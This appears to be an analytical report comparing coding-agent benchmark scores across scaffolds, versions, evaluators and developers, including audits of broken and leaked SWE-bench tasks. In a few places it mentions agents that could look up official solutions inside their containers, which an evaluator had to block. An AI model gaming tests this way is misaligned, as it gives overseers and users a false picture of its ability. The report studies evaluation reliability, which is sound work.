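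A single run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could have led researchers to report a scaffold effect that two runs together did not support. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Costs varied more than scores, as in HarnessTax. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. But short instructions don't guarantee low costs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because the model took more steps, and each step sends the history again.

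Two smaller comparisons support this. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested three scaffolds with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* also reports that the scaffold affected success less than the researchers expected, but could double the cost of a solved task from $0.35 to $0.70.

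### New releases of the same scaffold

A scaffold's name alone doesn't identify the version used, because popular scaffolds change several times a week. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode and 12 for Codex. Many of these tools update themselves or prompt users to update.

The researchers tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one unchanged model to see how the updates affect a score. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The average share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time, but token use rose by more than 70% between the earliest and latest releases. One update, published a day after the previous version, raised token use by 52%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%.

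Chance could explain some of the differences in score between releases, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues rule it out because the two runs agreed closely. Between those runs, 12.3% of verdicts changed, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each release's average. With that much variation, 35 equally good releases would be expected to span about 10 points. The actual range was 16 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but by less than the range suggests.

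A faulty release can also lower a model's score. The researchers left out version 0.0.11 because a bug had made many of its tools unavailable. An evaluator who installed that version without noticing the bug would have published a poor score for the model.

### Why some gaps are so much larger

Some of the largest gaps arise when the scaffold is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite *Claw-SWE-bench*, in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. In a broad comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three Codex runs never started because the service hosting the model rejected the request format. Anyone using Codex with that model and service would have the same problem, but the failure doesn't measure how well the model writes code.

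Stronger models seem to depend less on the scaffold. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and Claude Opus 5.5's three scores in the table above are within 2 points of each other. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the parts of one scaffold separately. A planning step made weaker models more accurate, but mainly saved money for stronger ones. Capable models also did as well with only a shell as with a larger set of tools. Part of the pattern may come from the benchmark, since an agent that already solves 95% of the tasks can't gain much.

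The gap between the best and worst scaffolds also grows with the number compared. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations, with success rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. Each configuration made only 30 attempts, so the 16.7-point gap between first and last place is a difference of five successes. With the rerun variation that Liu and Han found, 12 equally good configurations would typically span about 15 points.

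Differences in which scaffolds and models were tested can also explain why studies disagree about whether the scaffold matters as much as the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* estimates that choosing the best scaffold improves the score about as much as choosing the best model. In *Agents' Last Exam*, which Liu and Han cite, scores span 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models with the same scaffold. Adding one weak model or one poorly connected scaffold could change either comparison.

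### The better scaffold depends on the model

If every scaffold added a fixed number of points, an evaluator could subtract that number and compare the models. Write S(a, m) for the score of model m with scaffold a. For two scaffolds, a and b, and two models, m and n, a fixed correction works only if the interaction

[S(a, m) − S(b, m)] − [S(a, n) − S(b, n)]

is zero, which means that the lead of one scaffold over the other is the same for both models.

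*Coding Agents Have Converged* used submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to test whether the gap between two scaffolds changes with the model. The change was significant in six of nine tests after the Holm correction. For example, the scaffold from the company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. EPAM's scaffold and another called Agentless switched order when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, and the gap between them shifted by 15 points.

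The teams behind these submissions kept improving their software. EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some of the interactions may therefore reflect how much work a team put into a particular combination of scaffold and model.

Controlled experiments also show that which scaffold scores higher can depend on the model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' runs, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, while Qwen3-32B did better with R2E-Gym. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. That lead was the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, so it probably overstates the true effect. On the larger set, it shrank to less than 2 points.

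Liu and Han traced part of OpenCode's deficit to its handling of long responses. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. They raised the limit and reran 73 affected tasks twice, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). The gain is six or seven tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the full set, so the length limit seems to explain only a small part of the deficit.

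The ranking of scaffolds can also change with the type of task. On the 26 multimodal tasks in *Harness-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 60.9 out of 100 with Claude Code and 28.1 with Codex, but in Runta's software engineering tasks, the same model had its highest success rate with Codex. Arjmandi found that with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own agent software was 9 points behind a neutral scaffold on repository tasks but 24 points ahead on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and only 19 of the 80 tasks were contest problems, so the finding needs a new test.

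The scaffold can change how much better a new model appears. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, moving to a larger model raised the AUC by 0.0152 with the pi scaffold, more than twice the gain with either of the other two.

### Scaffolds in security tests

When an agent searches for vulnerabilities, the scaffold can limit recall before the model reads any code. The fixed rules in the Pillow scans did this, and a better model with the same rules would still have missed the flaws they left out. A final check can also lose real flaws, as happened when the models reviewed their own findings on Conduit. This can be worthwhile if the check removes many more false reports than real flaws, but recall and precision then partly reflect the scaffold's filters.

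The scaffold also affects scores when agents write code that has to be secure. Tunguz, in *aftermarket harnesses*, cites an April 2026 comparison by Endor Labs, a security company, on its Agent Security League benchmark. GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 61.5% of tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, another company's coding product. For Claude Opus 4.7, Tunguz gives 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. These scores measure whether the code works, so they don't show that Cursor makes code safer or helps a model find flaws.

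The gap between the two models depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 26 points when each model runs in its own developer's product, but by only 4 when both run in Cursor.

### A common scaffold or the developer's own product

Epoch AI recommends comparing models with a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent. Every model then gets the same tools and instructions, and other evaluators can easily rerun a small, open scaffold. Adapting the scaffold to each model makes direct comparisons harder and may tune the scaffold to the benchmark. But Epoch AI says evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best current agents can do.

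A common scaffold may suit some models better than others. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one scaffold's trajectories lost as much as 29 points when run on another, while models without that training varied far less. A common scaffold would understate what a model trained this way can do for customers who use it with the scaffold it was trained on.

Direct tests have not found a clear average advantage for developers' own scaffolds. Arjmandi ran the same 80 tasks with each developer's scaffold and with a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower with its developer's scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The confidence interval for Opus 4.8 runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points, so a substantial advantage or disadvantage is still possible. In Liu and Han's larger test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two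 scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Both approaches produce valid scores, but for different purposes. A developer choosing a product needs the score of that product, with its version number. A researcher comparing two models needs to run both in the same scaffold, and preferably in a second one to check that the ranking stays the same. *Harbor-Index*, from the makers of Terminal-Bench, uses both types of scaffold to select its tasks. It runs models from three companies in each company's own command-line product and in a common agent called Terminus-2, with three attempts at each task.

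*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that, on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice among comparable frontier models. Liu and Han's results don't support that as a general rule, since changing the model altered twice as many verdicts as changing the scaffold. The scaffold is still worth naming. For example, one vendor advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code with the same model, and a reader can't check a claim that small without knowing the versions of both scaffolds and the number of runs.

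### Several attempts behind one pass@1

A scaffold can make several attempts at a task, compare the patches and submit one. The leaderboard counts one submission per task, so the score may be labeled pass@1. That label is accurate for the whole system, but the score does not measure the model's chance of solving a task in a single attempt.

When a scaffold generates k patches and submits one, its effect on the score depends on how well it selects among them. If it selects at random, the score equals the agent's pass@1. If it always selects a correct patch when there is one, the score rises to the agent's pass@k. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym. With the same model, a scaffold that made five attempts and selected perfectly would gain 18.5 points, and one that achieved half that gain would score 43.7%.

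A scaffold that makes five attempts may fairly choose one by running the project's existing tests or by asking a model to review the patches, because a user could do the same. If the evaluator picks the attempt that passes the hidden tests, the result is pass@5, even if it is reported under another name. *Pairing Matters* limited one staged scaffold to a single candidate patch and turned off its internal tests so that selection would not affect the comparison.

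Publishing the best of several complete runs has a smaller effect, because good and bad luck on individual tasks mostly cancel out within a run. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five runs is on average 1.7 points above the agent's true score, and the best of ten is 2.3 points above. On a single task, keeping the best attempt can raise the score nearly as much as using a larger model. In the flight-delay experiment, keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median AUC by 0.0081, while using the larger model raised the average by 0.0091.

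## Do independent evaluators get the coding scores that developers publish?

Independent evaluators often get coding scores several points lower than those developers publish, though some match exactly and a few are higher. Developers choose the scaffold, the reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before it acts) and the number of runs behind each score they announce. Websites such as LLM Stats, which lists 99 models for SWE-bench Verified alone, then copy these scores. Independent evaluators have tested many of the same models, usually with one small scaffold for all of them.

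### Eleven models on SWE-bench Verified

Vals AI tests models on all 500 tasks with mini-SWE-agent. It lists 88 results, and every score is a multiple of 0.2 points, as it would be if Vals AI ran each system once.

The table compares eleven of these results with the developers' own scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5, gives the figures for Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest come from secondary sources: the aggregator There's An AI For That, Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), AiNews' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 to Boost Professional Productivity and Agentic Work*, and gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*. A dash means the source gives neither the effort nor the number of runs.

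| Model | Developer's score (%) | Independent score (%) | Difference (points) | Developer's effort and runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0 | maximum, 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6 | 82.0 | 5.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 2.6 | 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | 4.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | – |
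| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 78.8 | 1.8 | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 6.0 | 4 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4 | 68.8 | 11.6 | – |

The developers' scores are all at least as high as the independent ones, and the average difference is 4.5 points. Seven of the pairs differ by more than about 4 points. Two runs of the same agent rarely differ by that much, so luck can't explain most of the differences.

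Independent evaluators' scores tend to agree more closely with one another than with developers' scores. Vals AI reports 60.8% for GPT-5 Mini, and the official "bash only" leaderboard, which also uses mini-SWE-agent, lists 59.9%. For Devstral-2, Vals AI reports 62.8%, while Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 63.5% over ten runs with their own small scaffold. LayerLens' two runs of Qwen3.7 Max scored 70.6% and 72.8%, which means all three independent runs of that model were more than 7 points below the developer's figure.

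Scores don't always match. Liu and Han measured 79.3% for Qwen3.8-27B with mini-SWE-agent on about 445 of the tasks, whereas Vals AI reports 86.0% on the full set. Results from the same scaffold can vary if the effort, time limits or serving software differ.

The match for Fable 5 is the best documented. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports the same maximum effort setting that Anthropic used, and in both tests Opus 4.8 handled requests that Fable 5 refused. Agreement to the decimal place is still partly luck, because a single run at this score level probably has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.9 points. High scores also leave less room for results to differ. A better scaffold that solved one in ten of the failed tasks would add 3 points to a score of 70% but only half a point to a score of 95%.

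That doesn't explain why the difference fell from 5.6 points for Opus 4.7 to zero for Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's scores for the two models are only a point apart. A change in one of the two setups is a more likely explanation.

This comparison excludes newer OpenAI models because OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

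Princeton's HAL leaderboard includes some of the same models, but it tests them on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has only 50 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% at high effort in one run with SWE-Agent, 5 points below Anthropic's figure. The binomial standard error is 6 points, so the result is too imprecise to confirm or contradict that figure. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%. Cost helps explain why repeats are rare. The Sonnet 4.5 run cost $464, and the two Opus 4.1 runs averaged $1,351.

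### Epoch AI's upgrade

Epoch AI's experience suggests that an independent evaluator can underestimate models. On 12 February 2026, it released version 2.0.0 of its SWE-bench Verified test, with a new scaffold, new environments and new token limits, and retested key models. Its changelog records that performance improved "significantly", but not by how much. Its default graph now excludes results from before the upgrade.

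According to gu-log, Epoch AI measured 68% for GPT-5.1, compared with OpenAI's 76.3%, and 74% for GPT-5.2, compared with 80%. Epoch AI's two scores are not in its changelog, and it is unclear from gu-log whether they date from before or after the upgrade. They are plausible either way, because Vals AI's scores for the same models are each only 1.8 points higher.

The upgrade changed three things at once, so the total scores don't show how much each contributed. The new setup removes several possible handicaps. One editing tool follows Anthropic's format and another follows OpenAI's, so models from both companies get a familiar kind of tool. The scaffold shows the model its remaining token budget after every turn. Models almost never reach the new token limits unless they get stuck in a loop.

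A day later, Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex as alternative scaffolds and fixed a bug in how it counted the reasoning tokens of Google's models. It does not expect those changes to affect existing scores.

gu-log attributes the 8-point gap for GPT-5.1 to the scaffold. That is possible, since Epoch AI found that the scaffold alone could move GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. But OpenAI's tasks, effort and number of runs may have differed too.

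The official "bash only" leaderboard has also changed its setup. SWE-bench's maintainers warn that results from versions 1.x and 2.x of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable. Version 1.x reads commands from the model's text, while 2.x uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. The maintainers set the temperature to 0 for 1.x where a model allowed it, but leave it at the default for 2.x. They say they don't tune the setup to reach higher scores. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run of this leaderboard because the results did not come from the labs, but noted that updates are infrequent.

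### Eight scores for GPT-5.5

Several organisations have tested the same models on the same 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which allows a closer comparison of their results. The version matters because 2.1, which replaced 2.0, included repairs to 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

The developers' scores in the table come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) for OpenAI and the system card for Anthropic. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent at high effort and made five attempts at each task. R&D World doesn't give the scaffold or number of runs for OpenAI's scores. The next two columns come from the official leaderboard, for which the Terminal-Bench team also made five attempts per task, using each company's own product in the first column and Terminus 2 in the second. GPT-6 Astra's result comes instead from a later copy of the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The last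 column comes from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, which is based on three attempts per task.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Official board, company's product | Official board, Terminus 2 | Vals AI's runs, Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 87.4 ± 1.8 | – | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8 | – | – | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.3 | – | – | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.5 | – | – | 77.5 |
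| GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | 83.4 ± 2.2 | 78.2 ± 2.4 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 80.4 ± 2.3 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7 | 78.9 ± 2.5 | 74.6 ± 2.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 70.7 ± 2.9 | 70.3 ± 2.9 | 70.8 |

The last two columns differ by at most 2.7 points, and neither evaluator's scores are consistently higher. Two independent teams can therefore get similar results when they use the same scaffold and version. The developers' scores are 3 to 12 points above Vals AI's.

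Harbor, which maintains the official leaderboard, got 81% for GPT-5.5 with mini-SWE-agent at the "xhigh" effort setting. Anthropic repeated that configuration on its own computers and got 83%. Vals AI tested the model in Codex and in another coding product, Factory, and got 57.3% in both. Together with the four earlier results, GPT-5.5's scores on the same tasks range from 57.3% to 88.0%.

Vals AI's result with Codex is 26 points below the official one with the same product, possibly because the reasoning effort was lower. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* warns that some products set or adjust the effort in ways that an evaluator can't see or correct. Vals AI's attempts with Codex took about three and a half minutes on average, half as long as those with Terminus 2, which would fit a lower setting. An independent score can therefore be much less representative than the developer's.

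Gemini 4 Argon may be another example. Vals AI scored it at 57.7%, 13 points below the older Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same scaffold. Its attempts took twice as long, so it may have failed some tasks because of time limits.

Which company leads can depend on who reports the scores. GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 4.6 points in OpenAI's figures (88.0% to 83.4%), but Fable 5 leads by 0.9 points in Anthropic's (84.3% to 83.4%). The two models are practically level on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's figures for Claude models are close to the official results with Claude Code, so OpenAI probably took them from the leaderboard instead of running the models itself. Anthropic's system card uses the official Codex result for GPT-5.5.

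Most of the newest models lack a developer score and an independent score that can be compared directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which can't be compared with the 87% that independent evaluators measured on version 2.1. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured 64.1% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 65.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's site lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, in Claude Code at maximum effort. These results help compare the models, but they don't test the three developers' claims.

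### Switching to the developer's scaffold

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, ran some OpenAI models with both a common scaffold and OpenAI's own. The evaluation covers 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. CAIS ran the GPT models at "xhigh" effort but does not say how many runs it did.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex |
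|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | – |

With the Terminus-2 scaffold, the GPT models scored 7 to 16 points below OpenAI's figures. Switching to Codex closed 58% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 77% for the mini version and 98% for the nano version, so most of the disagreement came from the scaffold. The remaining gap averages 2.3 points. If a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a test of this size, chance would produce an average shortfall that large across three comparisons only about 2% of the time.

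CAIS's runs differed from OpenAI's in other ways that could account for the remainder. CAIS had to fix several faults in the evaluation software, and it blocked two ways an agent could look up the solution. Its containers had 8 processors and 16 GB of memory, and each task had a limit of 100 minutes.

The two Claude models scored at least about as high in CAIS's test as in Anthropic's, and Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher. Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 reached 59.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses a standardised scaffold, 1.4 points above OpenAI's own result. Independent scores are therefore not always lower, and whether a developer's claim looks too high or too low can depend on which common scaffold the evaluator chooses.

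### Omitted tasks, refusals and interfaces

A developer who leaves out tasks that don't run reliably changes the benchmark slightly. If OpenAI used 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for GPT-5.1, as it did for GPT-5, a score of 76.3% means the model solved 364. Its score on the full set would then be between 72.8%, if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 77.4%, if it solved them all. Even the lower figure is 3 points above Vals AI's, so the omission can't account for the whole difference.

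The true effect is probably much smaller, because evaluators usually drop tasks for technical reasons, such as a test that needs network access. Epoch AI found that leaving out the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the "bash only" leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16 on that leaderboard, so they are not all unusually hard.

How evaluators choose which tasks to omit matters as much as how many they omit. For ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its compiled form, Anthropic excluded 34 of 200 tasks because the original program passed less than 90% of the task's tests. That rule doesn't depend on how Claude performed, whereas choosing exclusions after looking at the model's failures would raise its score.

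Refusals also complicate scoring. Fable 5 has safeguards that block some requests about security and biology. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Anthropic's attempts triggered a refusal, and Opus 4.8 then finished the task. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scored 88.0%, compared with 84.3% for Fable 5.

An evaluator can score attempts that used a fallback model by their actual results or count them all as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports both scores for Fable 5's successor on Terminal-Bench 2.1: 85.0% with the fallback models' help and 79.0% with those attempts counted as failures. Of 267 attempts, 23 needed help, and the difference between the scores implies that 16 of those succeeded. The first score describes what a customer would get with the fallback turned on, and the second is closer to what the model achieves alone.

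The interface can also affect scores, as the tests of providers showed. OpenAI says it runs its evaluations in a research environment or through its API, where the instructions and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT.

### How many runs developers average

Anthropic gives more detail than OpenAI about repeated runs. Its SWE-bench scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are averages over five trials, and its Terminal-Bench scores cover five attempts at each of the 89 tasks. It also reports five-trial averages on FrontierCode and FrontierSWE. Keenable reports that Anthropic used 25 trials for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

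Averaging 25 runs instead of five would typically cut the standard error from about 0.7 points to 0.3, but it would not reduce differences between setups. Opus 4.6 has the most runs in the SWE-bench Verified table, and Vals AI's score for it is still 2.6 points lower than the developer's.

OpenAI does not say how many trials it ran for the coding benchmarks in its GPT-6 Astra announcement, but it does say that scores are "the maximum at any effort". If five effort levels were equally good and each had one run, taking the maximum would inflate the score as much as publishing the best of five runs, typically by about 1.7 points. The bias would be smaller if one level were clearly the best, or if OpenAI averaged several runs at each level. Readers can't calculate the bias without the results from each effort level.

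The secondary sources for Google's 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified give no number of runs. MiniMax is listed as averaging four.

### A simpler test

Independent and published scores agree more closely on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The model answers each question once without tools, so evaluators don't have to choose a scaffold. Epoch AI compared its own results with published scores for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

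| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI found no significant difference for any of the eight and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But a gap had to reach 4 to 6 points to count as significant, so the test could have missed smaller ones. The threshold was that high mainly because the error bars included the variation expected from choosing different questions. Both sides used the same questions, so narrower error bars would have been appropriate.

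The sizes of the gaps, all under 3 points, are better evidence. Excluding Mistral Large, whose figure came from a third party that the company endorsed, the seven self-reported scores average 1.1 points above Epoch AI's. On SWE-bench Verified, the average difference was four times as large. This comparison involves different models and evaluators, but it suggests that the extra choices in an agent benchmark cause much of the disagreement.

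Developers' and independent evaluators' scores can differ widely even on a simple test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the evaluation settings, but could not identify the exact cause because developers often don't publish the prompt and temperature.

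*How We Built This* describes a broader comparison, across many kinds of benchmark, in which developers' scores were typically 0.2 points higher on average than independent ones. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched pairs of scores by March 2026. The project also set aside pairs with unusually large gaps to guard against data errors, which could remove some of the cases that matter most here.

### What would count as selective reporting?

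Selective reporting means choosing what to publish after seeing the results. It could explain the one-sided differences on SWE-bench Verified, but they would also appear if developers had better scaffolds than Vals AI.

Publishing the best of several complete runs cannot explain the larger gaps, since even the best of ten is typically only about 2 points too high. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.1 is 6.5 points higher than Vals AI's, and a company would need tens of thousands of runs to gain that much this way. Choosing the best of several attempts at each task could produce a gap that large, as could using a different scaffold.

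Stronger evidence would be a developer's score that independent evaluators repeatedly failed to reach using the developer's own scaffold, version, effort and tasks. The closest case here is GPT-5.5, which scored 88.0% in OpenAI's figures and 83.4% on the official board with Codex, but the published details don't establish that OpenAI used the same version and effort. Smaller gaps can arise without any motive to flatter a model. Anthropic scored GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, 2 points higher than Harbor did in what was meant to be the same configuration.

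A company's internal records would show whether it ran more trials than it averaged, dropped tasks after a model failed them, or tried several scaffolds and kept the most favourable one. Outsiders rarely see these records, but they can check whether the company tests its own models and its competitors' models the same way.

Anthropic replaced Terminus-2 with mini-SWE-agent as its scaffold for Terminal-Bench because Terminus-2 caused 2.7 times as many timeouts at "xhigh" effort. The change helped Anthropic's own model more. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, 8 points above the official result with Terminus-2, while GPT-5.5 gained 3 to 5 points. It is less likely that Anthropic chose the scaffold to favour its own model, because it gave a technical reason, also ran GPT-5.5 with the new scaffold, and put GPT-5.5's higher Codex score in its summary table.

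OpenAI's treatment of FrontierCode is also ambiguous. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an additional instruction to avoid unnecessary test files and write "clean, mergeable code". FrontierCode grades the quality of a patch as well as whether it works, so the instruction may raise the score. OpenAI disclosed the text and said that it resembles part of Codex's normal instructions and was not optimised for the benchmark. A Codex user would therefore get a similar instruction, but an evaluator who called the model directly would not.

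The announcement includes some benchmarks on which GPT-6 Astra trails other models. The model scored 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, compared with 53.5% for Fable 5, and trailed Claude Opus 5 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. An announcement without such results would be a warning sign, especially if the company had reported the same benchmarks for its previous model.

### Under-tested models or tuned tests?

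One possible explanation is that independent evaluators fail to get a model's best performance. Epoch AI's upgrade supports this directly, since the same models scored higher after it. The CAIS results also support it, because OpenAI's models made up most of their deficit when run in Codex. A developer knows which tools and settings suit its model, and customers who use its products benefit from that knowledge.

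The other possible explanation is that developers adapt their setups to the test. They can see which tasks fail, revise the prompt and run the benchmark again, which outsiders with less money and time seldom do. In one small public example, Anthropic reported 81.4% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified with a modified prompt and 80.8% without it. If both are averages over 25 trials, a gain of that size could be due to chance, but several such changes could add up.

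Both readings can be true of the same score, and running the developer's scaffold elsewhere can't distinguish them, because a scaffold tuned to the benchmark would reproduce its high score too. A better test is to use tasks the developer has never seen. Scale AI keeps a private set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, on which Wombatech lists Opus 4.6 at 47.1%. A lower score than on the public set could just mean that the private tasks are harder, so an evaluator would need to run both a common scaffold and the developer's on each set. If the developer's scaffold scored 10 points higher than the common one on the public tasks but no higher on the private ones, tuning would be the likely explanation.

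## What happens to scores when broken tasks are fixed and leaked answers are removed?

A score can repeat to the decimal place and still be wrong. If a hidden test demands a function name that the issue never mentions, it rejects correct patches in the first run and in the hundredth. If the agent's container holds a copy of the official fix, the agent can find it every time. Averaging over runs reduces random variation but not errors like these. With a run-to-run standard deviation of s and a systematic error of b, the average of n runs has a typical error (the root mean square) of

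√(b² + s²/n)

If b is 4 points and s is 1.5, the typical error is 4.3 points for one run and still 4.0 for the average of 25 runs. To estimate b, someone has to examine the tasks and rerun systems under corrected conditions. Several teams did this in 2026, and many of them sell models, benchmarks or evaluation services.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, citing faulty tests and memorised solutions. It had checked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. OpenAI judged the tests seriously flawed in 59.4% of these tasks (about 82).

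The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests check for something that isn't described in the issue. One SymPy task takes its tests from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the agent sees only one of the three.

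The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks. Strong models may be good at guessing what the tests require, or they may have seen the fixes in training.

OpenAI has some evidence for the second explanation, memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter that the issue doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points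 memorisation adds to a score. Rerunning the benchmark can't remove that effect, because the model still has the memorised information.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated each flagged task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which doesn't include any that the filter missed.

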